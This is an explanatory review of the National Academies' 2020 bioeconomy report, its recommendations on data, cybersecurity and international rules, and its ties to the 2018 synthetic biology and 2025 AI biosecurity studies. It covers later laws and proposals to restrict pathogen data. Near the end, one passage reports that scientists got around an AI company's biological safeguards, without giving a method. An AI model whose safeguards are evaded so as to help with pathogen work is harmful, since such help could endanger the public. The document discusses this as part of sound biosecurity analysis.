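Biden's bioeconomy order covered supply chains but not the review of foreign investment. Three days later, a separate order directed the committee that reviews foreign investment to consider biotechnology and Americans' sensitive data, but it did not create the group of experts that the 2020 National Academies committee wanted. The bioeconomy order also directed the Director of National Intelligence to prepare classified assessments of how foreign adversaries obtain American biological data. These assessments could draw on evidence the National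 Academies committee had not seen.

Congress went further than the committee had proposed. The BIOSECURE Act stops federal agencies from buying equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern". The version the House passed in September 2024, by 306 votes to 81, named BGI, the Chinese sequencing company the committee had worried about, and four other companies. Congress dropped the bill from that year's defense act but included a revised version in the next one, which the president signed on December 18, 2025. The final text names no companies but requires the White House budget office to publish a list by December 18, 2026.

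The act addresses the dependence on foreign suppliers that concerned the committee, but through purchasing bans, which the committee did not recommend. According to the Council on Competitiveness, the Commission found that 79% of US pharmaceutical companies depend on Chinese contract firms for manufacturing. That figure is a share of companies, so it does not show which medicines would run short if the contracts ended. Recommendation 5 was meant to provide that kind of information.

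### Cybersecurity practice

In Recommendation 6, the committee advised everyone in the bioeconomy to adopt good cybersecurity practices. It suggested staff training, NIST's general framework for managing cyber risk and, for some organizations, a chief information security officer. It was mainly concerned about small companies and universities, which may not realize that anyone would attack them. The committee also discussed requiring makers of laboratory instruments to provide security updates for as long as a device is in use. Manufacturers could plan for this requirement in new products, but applying it to old ones would be very difficult.

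The 2022 order directed the Department of Homeland Security to recommend practices for biological data on federal computers. It also directed NIST to consider laboratory software when setting security standards for programs the government buys. Such standards can put more pressure on software makers than voluntary advice does. The revocation cancelled both instructions. Private efforts continued separately. World Bio Market Insights reported that an industry group, the Bioeconomy Information Sharing and Analysis Center (BIO-ISAC), had released tools including a questionnaire to guide laboratories through buying equipment.

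### Databases and encrypted data

In Recommendation 7 the committee asked science funding agencies to spend more on modernizing public biological databases, correcting their errors and protecting them from tampering. It recognized that this money might otherwise go to new research, but called objecting on those grounds "myopic", because the public had already paid to collect the data and nobody can foresee all its uses.

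The committee discussed digital signatures as one protection. The publisher of a dataset runs it through a formula that produces a short fingerprint, then signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone can use the publisher's public key to check the signature and recompute the fingerprint from their own copy. If one letter of a DNA sequence has changed, the fingerprints will not match. Users can safely get the file from anyone, even through a file-sharing network, because the check does not depend on who supplied it. The hard part is running a trustworthy directory of which public key belongs to which institution.

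Signatures do not keep data secret. For that the committee looked at secure multiparty computation, which lets computers work on data they cannot read. In a simple version, two hospitals want to know how many patients they have in total with a rare mutation, without revealing their own numbers. They use two computers run by separate organizations, and do all sums on a scale that returns to 0 after 99:

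- The first hospital has 12 patients. It picks a random number, 57, for computer A and sends 55 to computer B, because 57 + 55 = 112, which counts as 12.
- The second hospital has 30 patients. It sends 81 to A and 49 to B, because 81 + 49 = 130, which counts as 30.
- A adds 57 and 81 and gets 38. B adds 55 and 49 and gets 4.
- The two results add up to 42, the correct total.

Each computer receives only random-looking numbers, so neither can work out a hospital's count unless the two combine their numbers. Mathematicians have proved that any computation can be done on encrypted data, but the general method is far too slow to use, so researchers design a special method for each type of problem. Searching an encrypted database, for example, often takes only a few times as long as an ordinary search. In 2020, many operations that biologists wanted still had no practical method. The technique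 hides only the inputs, so an answer such as "one patient" can still identify someone.

The 2022 order's Data for the Bioeconomy Initiative required the White House science office to identify the most important biological data, plan how to fill gaps and protect the data from theft, manipulation and deletion. This is close to Recommendation 7, but the order did not itself provide money for databases. The office published its proposals in December 2023, but they lost their mandate when the order was revoked 15 months later.

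### Sharing warnings and checking shared code

In Recommendation 8, "Safeguarding the Bioeconomy" advised bioeconomy companies and laboratories to join an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) or consider starting a new one. Organizations in a sector use an ISAC to warn each other about cyberattacks. If hackers attack one company, the others can then fix the same weakness before the attackers reach them.

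None of the existing information-sharing centers suited the bioeconomy well. Each served one of the sectors the government classes as critical infrastructure, such as health care or food and agriculture, and the bioeconomy overlaps several. Health companies that shared information only with each other could miss a campaign that also targeted seed companies and enzyme makers. Centers also vet new members, and a start-up with little history has difficulty passing. The committee wanted the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to bring people together to discuss the options.

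The same group was to consider an official repository for the most widely used open-source biology software. Its managers would take one version of each program, audit it and put it under change control. Anyone could still download the code and alter their own copy, but only authorized people could change the official version, and only after an audit and tests. This would make it much harder to slip in harmful code unnoticed. The National Academies did not want to impose such rules on every graduate student's project, and noted that common open-source licenses would prevent the managers from limiting the code to members.

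BIO-ISAC launched in August 2021 as an international nonprofit, according to Dotmatics' *BIO-ISAC Founded to Protect and Build Resilience From Increasing Attacks* (2021), a press release from a laboratory software company whose vice president joined the board. R&D World's *BIO-ISAC formed to protect bioeconomy infrastructure from increasing attacks* lists its members' fields as drugs, biomanufacturing, agriculture, hardware, software and national security. The committee thought the existing centers lacked that range. BIO-ISAC later partnered with the New York branch of InfraGard, the FBI's network for protecting infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *BIO-ISAC Partners with NY Metro*.

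In May 2023 the center and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory ran a two-day exercise for several dozen specialists. *Going Viral* (Ratcliff, Sage and colleagues, 2023) describes the scenario, a fictional US outbreak of Nipah virus. Regulators authorize a new vaccine, and a rumor spreads online that it damages the lungs of Hispanic people. Leaked documents then seem to confirm the rumor. Next, BIO-ISAC announces a flaw in a commercial DNA sequencer that would let an intruder alter its results remotely. Participants had to decide which information to trust and what they would do, but their decisions did not change the story.

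The main finding was that nobody had clearly defined who is responsible for most parts of preparing for or responding to such an attack. Early on, some groups suspected that someone was spreading the rumor maliciously, but none proposed a way to find out. The exercise supports the committee's concern about gaps between agencies, but it does not show how likely such an attack is, because the organizers wrote the scenario.

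Ratcliff and colleagues cite the 2020 report for the bioeconomy's size and for the risks of large datasets, open-source software and exchanging data over the internet. This is one of the few documented cases of the report's influence, but it shows only that the center's staff used the report, not that the report led to the center's founding. Ratcliff and colleagues also misread the valuation. They say the bioeconomy "currently" makes up 5% to 7% of GDP, but the committee gave the upper figure as a hypothetical.

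The 2022 order directed Homeland Security to share more threat information with the industry, which is roughly what the committee had asked the department's cybersecurity agency to do. BIO-ISAC could operate without the order, so the change of president put this recommendation at less risk than most of the others.

### International cooperation and limits on data

In Recommendation 9 the committee asked the government to work through the World Trade Organization, the OECD and direct talks with other countries to promote growth, strengthen shared rules and create a "level playing field". Some of the complaints behind this recommendation were about trade. For example, China made American companies finish the US approval process for a drug before starting the Chinese one, which left them less time to sell it under patent.

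The 2022 order's international aims included joint research and open sharing of genetic sequences. The National Academies also followed up themselves. Their *New International Bioeconomy Forum Strengthens Engagement Between U.S. and India* describes plans for a forum to launch in early 2025 and explicitly refers to their own 2020 advice on working with international partners.

Recommendation 9 was also the committee's main answer to asymmetric access, the concern behind the whole study. It proposed negotiation and did not recommend closing American databases to countries that keep theirs closed. The Justice Department later took a more restrictive approach. Its rule on bulk sensitive data, which took effect in April 2025, limits transactions that would give access to Americans' data to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Venezuela, or people and companies tied to those countries.

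The limits depend on the type of data and how many Americans it covers over 12 months:

| Type of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other large-scale molecular data, such as a person's proteins | 1,000 people |
| Personal health data | 10,000 people |

For genomic data above the threshold, the rule generally bans the transaction outright, and it also covers samples from which someone could obtain the data. A hospital that sent blood from 150 patients to a Chinese company for sequencing would normally break it. The rule has exemptions, including one for federally funded research. It still applies when the data is encrypted or has names removed, so computing on encrypted genomes would not by itself make a banned transaction legal.

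The department wrote the rule to carry out a February 2024 executive order on sensitive personal data in general, including financial and location records. The rule addresses the committee's worry about cheap foreign sequencing more directly than any of the committee's recommendations. But it reduces the asymmetry only by restricting access to American data, and doesn't give American researchers more access to Chinese data.

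## How does it connect the 2018 synthetic biology study with the 2025 study of AI?

The Justice Department's rule protects data about people. Two of the National Academies' reports, *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018) and *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), address a different danger, that someone could use advances in biology to make a weapon. *Safeguarding the Bioeconomy* came out between them and shares some of their concerns, but it connects them only weakly. Its passage on biological weapons cites the 2018 study briefly, and the 2025 committee built directly on that study.

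| | 2018 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Defense Department | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Defense Department and National Academy of Sciences |
| Question | Which misuses of synthetic biology deserve the most concern? | What is the bioeconomy worth, and what could harm it? | How much do AI tools trained on biological data add to the danger, and how can they help defend against it? |
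| Method | Ranking of 12 possible misuses on four factors | A definition, a valuation and an unranked survey of risks | Review of what AI adds at each step of designing and making a biological agent |
| Main finding | Known viruses, altered bacteria and chemicals made inside the body deserve the most concern | The bioeconomy is large, and both neglect and poor protection could damage it | AI tools can design toxins but not a new virus, mainly for lack of data |

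### How the 2018 study ranked the dangers

The Defense Department wanted to know which misuses of synthetic biology to worry about, when they might become possible and what could reduce the danger. A committee of 13, chaired by Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan, judged each possible misuse on four factors:

- how easy the technology is to use;
- how well the result would work as a weapon;
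- what skills and resources an attacker would need;
- how well the country could prevent an attack or limit the harm.

The 2018 study ranked three misuses of synthetic biology as the most concerning. Two of them, re-creating known viruses and making existing bacteria more dangerous, ranked high because the technology was readily usable. The third, using microbes to produce harmful chemicals inside the body, was so new that existing defenses might not work. Making existing viruses more dangerous ranked slightly lower. Creating an entirely new pathogen ranked near the bottom because scientists knew too little about what a new virus or bacterium needs to survive.

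The rankings are relative and rest on expert judgment, so a high rank does not mean that an attack is likely. The framework is useful because it shows what would have to change for a danger to grow. For each misuse, the committee listed the technical obstacles and the developments that might remove them, and marked the developments that commercial demand would probably drive. That last step is the 2018 study's closest link to the subject of the 2020 one, since it implies that a growing bioeconomy would remove some of the obstacles to weapons.

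Data and computing had a supporting role in the National Academies' 2018 study of synthetic biology. The committee counted DNA sequences in public databases among the accessible materials that make it easier to create and alter pathogens. It also thought that machine learning, combined with automated laboratories, could let someone test many variants without knowing much about why any of them worked. It warned that widely available health and genomic data might make it easier to target particular groups, and that someone could submit false sequences to public databases to hide their work or sabotage others' detection efforts.

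The committee expected computing to help with defense too, for example by detecting an attack or tracing its source. It thought the government relied too much on lists of dangerous pathogens, which would not cover everything synthetic biology could produce.

### The 2020 passage on biological weapons

The 2020 committee covered these dangers in a few pages of its chapter on risks. It cited the 2018 study on which capabilities were most worrying, but did not repeat that study's ranking or apply its framework.

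Cold War weapons programs wanted pathogens that were deadlier or spread more easily, but the work took a lot of money, time and expertise. The National Academies argued in 2020 that newer tools could lower these barriers. Companies around the world sold DNA made to order, and scientists had already rebuilt several viruses, including polio and 1918 influenza, from their known sequences, but altering a pathogen was still technically difficult.

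The hardest parts of making a biological weapon are growing an organism in quantity, keeping it stable and delivering it to a target. The committee also pointed out that companies that use microbes to make products are working on some of the same problems. Their software might also help people alter pathogens if it became widely available outside the companies. The committee did not know how much of this knowledge would carry over, since industry works with different organisms, and it gave no case in which industrial know-how had helped a weapons program.

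"Safeguarding the Bioeconomy" described export controls as one partial protection. American companies need a license to send certain goods, technology and information to certain countries, and sharing controlled information with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. Research intended for publication is exempt. Controls also fail if another country sells the same item, so governments coordinate their lists through the Australia Group, an informal body.

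In 2018 the Commerce Department asked whether it should extend export controls to emerging technologies, possibly including biotechnology. It received 247 responses, and many respondents warned that imprecise controls would harm American research. The committee shared some of this concern, because controls can drive customers away from American firms and give foreign manufacturers a reason to avoid American parts.

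The committee regarded strong public health and animal health systems as the main defense. These systems help against any outbreak, whether or not someone caused it. The COVID-19 pandemic, which began as the report came out, showed how much harm a new pathogen could still do. None of the committee's nine recommendations is mainly about biological weapons or public health, so the passage had little effect on the advice.

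### What AI tools could and could not do in 2025

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI directed the Defense Department to commission the third study. Imperiale returned as co-chair of a 12-member committee, which held its public meetings between August and October 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, two months before the report came out.

The 2025 study covers AI-enabled biological tools, which are models trained on biological data to predict or design molecules, genes or organisms. The committee asked how much these tools add to what people could already do. The National Academies left out health records and general chatbots such as ChatGPT. The committee saw no classified information and did not try to estimate how likely an attack was.

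Biologists design something, build it, test it and learn from the result, then start again. AI helps most with ideas and design, and can also help analyze results. Someone still has to build the design in a laboratory and test whether it works, an obstacle the committee expected automated laboratories to reduce.

It examined three harmful uses, in order of difficulty:

- **Designing toxins.** Existing tools could do this, but a toxin does not spread from person to person, so the harm would probably be local.
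- **Making an existing pathogen more harmful.** Tools might predict a few specific features related to how severe a disease is, but there was too little data on the many interactions involved.
- **Designing a new virus.** No available tool could do this, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one.

The 2018 study had also ranked a new pathogen near the bottom, but for a somewhat different reason. The obstacle then was that scientists did not understand enough biology. With enough data, a trained model can find useful patterns that nobody understands, so the lack of an explanation matters less. This is why the 2025 committee paid so much attention to data.

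The National Academies compared biology with chess and Go. Programs can improve at those games without more data because the rules are fully known. Most of the relevant rules of biology are unknown, so a model has to learn from measurements. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from about 200,000 structures that scientists had determined experimentally and stored in the public Protein Data Bank. Few other kinds of biological data are as plentiful or well organized.

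If a capability needs a particular kind of data, the appearance of that data gives some warning. The committee therefore recommended an "if-then" strategy to the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models. For instance, if researchers clearly link viral sequences to the severity of disease, the government should test whether models can now predict severity or design for it. Once a capability passes a set threshold, officials would assess the risk with the four factors from 2018. The approach avoids restricting research based on guesses about the future, but it could miss a capability that arises from data nobody thought to watch.

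The 2025 committee also wanted federal agencies to fund public datasets suitable for training AI, treat their biological databases as "strategic assets" and record where the data came from. Those records matter more once models learn from the data, because an attacker who plants false results could make a model give wrong predictions, which could then enter the databases and mislead later models. The 2018 committee had worried about false sequences, and the 2020 committee had suggested digital signatures to detect tampering. The fuller records proposed in 2025 would also show which models had used the data.

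### Whether the 2020 report influenced the 2025 one

The 2025 report's call to treat databases as assets closely resembles the 2020 committee's advice, but there is little sign that it came from there. Neither the 2025 report's introduction nor the text of its chapter on data cites the 2020 report, though the introduction cites the 2018 study. The chapter mentions several government policies that already described AI and the data behind it as national assets, so the 2025 committee could easily have taken the idea from them.

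The membership lists also suggest that the 2018 study influenced the 2025 study more than the 2020 report did. Imperiale and Gigi Kwik Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University served on the 2018 and 2025 committees. Patrick Boyle of Ginkgo Bioworks was the only person on all three. Diane DiEuliis of the National Defense University served in 2018 and 2020, and by 2025 the National Academies listed her as a member of the Board on Life Sciences, one of the bodies responsible for the 2025 study. The 2020 and 2025 studies had no staff in common. Boyle or DiEuliis may have passed on ideas from the 2020 report, but the citations don't show it.

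The 2020 committee argued that nobody can foresee all the uses of well-kept data, and it was right about the value of public databases. AlphaFold, whose 2021 release drew wide attention, is a very good example of such an unforeseen use. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

The committee's neglect of trained models as a hazard is partly understandable, since AI tools for biology were much weaker when it met in 2019. But the 2018 study had already mentioned machine learning as a possible help to attackers, and *BIO PLUS X* (2019), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, covered the risks of biology converging with AI and other technologies. The committee's task was mostly economic, which probably explains why it saw data mainly as something to protect.

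### Evidence since the 2025 report

Brian Hie, of Stanford University and the Arc Institute, wrote the 2025 committee's background paper on AI models. In September 2025, six months after the report came out, Hie, Samuel King and colleagues announced that they had used AI models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. About 300 designs yielded 16 working viruses.

The result weakens the committee's conclusion but does not overturn it. The team used a small, well-studied virus as a guide, and the new viruses infect bacteria rather than people. A virus that causes a pandemic also has to spread between people and get past their immune systems, which is much harder to predict than whether a virus can reproduce. But the committee had said that no known dataset could train a model to design a virus, and genome sequences were enough to train a model that designed a simple virus.

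The experiment also comes close to one of the committee's own warning signs, a model that can "predictably" generate a new virus able to reproduce. The committee had said that the government should assess the risk of weapons if this happened. About 19 out of 20 designs failed, so whether the result was predictable is debatable, but waiting for a higher success rate would defeat the purpose of an early warning.

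Other tools have improved more gradually. In spring 2026, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reported "steady, incremental progress" in AI-enabled biological tools. It also found that AI coding agents had made computational biology easier. The 2025 committee thought that retraining a model for harmful purposes would take considerable expertise in both machine learning and biology, but coding agents may reduce the need for machine learning expertise.

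The committee left out general chatbots, which have also raised concerns. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that working scientists had got around its models' biological safeguards. The company did not claim that they meant harm. The case shows that safeguards can fail, but not that the models helped anyone make a weapon.

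Companies that make DNA to order can still screen what customers ask for, and the 2025 committee considered this an important control. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST has warned that current screening tools might miss dangerous sequences designed by AI. The committee had recognized this weakness and asked for more research on screening, including screening that uses AI.

### Proposals to restrict data

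If AI tools are limited by the data available, withholding some of it might keep dangerous capabilities out of reach. More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels for such controls.

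Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Level 1 covers basic sequences and structures from viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The higher levels cover information about how viruses behave, and the strictest controls apply to data about changes that could make a pandemic worse. For the most sensitive data, approved researchers would run their programs on a secure computer system. They could take away only results that had passed a check, and could not remove a model trained on highly hazardous data.

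Some evidence suggests that withholding data works. The developers of two leading models, ESM3 for proteins and Evo 2 for genomes, left out certain viral data, and both models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. But when some of the proposal's authors later trained Evo 2 further on the kind of sequences its developers had excluded, its predictions improved. Leaving data out of an open model therefore offers limited protection when other people can get the data and add it back, so Bloomfield and colleagues concentrate on new data that nobody has released.

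The 2025 committee was skeptical of restrictions. It argued that nobody can tell in advance which data will lead a model to make dangerous predictions. Someone might use the same knowledge to make a virus more harmful or to make sure that a virus used in a vaccine is harmless. Developers would therefore have to exclude large amounts of data, which the committee considered impractical and likely to hinder research.

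Bloomfield and colleagues think narrower categories are possible because they assume that a model's abilities closely follow the kind of data it learns from. They acknowledge that some models already predict how well viruses will do from sequences alone, and that their proposed levels would need revision if this proved generally true. The bacterial viruses are also some evidence that it is. So far, there is better evidence for excluding whole groups of viruses, as the developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 did, than for the finer distinctions between levels. Bloomfield and colleagues want researchers to test those distinctions by adding and removing particular datasets.

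The proposal partly conflicts with the Academies' calls in 2020 and 2025 for better-organized public databases. A commentary in War on the Rocks, an online security publication, makes a similar case for large datasets that work together. Most of the bioeconomy would be unaffected, because data on crops, enzymes and industrial microbes would stay at level 0. For dangerous viruses, however, improving a database could make it sensitive. A collection of sequences might move from level 1 to level 3 or 4 once researchers add measurements of what each variant does.

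Those measurements also help with vaccines and treatments, which are part of the public health defense the 2020 committee relied on. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on a pathogen during a serious outbreak, but much of the research to prepare for outbreaks has to happen earlier. National restrictions would also have the weakness the 2020 committee saw in export controls, since a laboratory in another country could publish similar data. Euronews (2026) reported in February that no universal framework governed these datasets and that developers' exclusions were voluntary.
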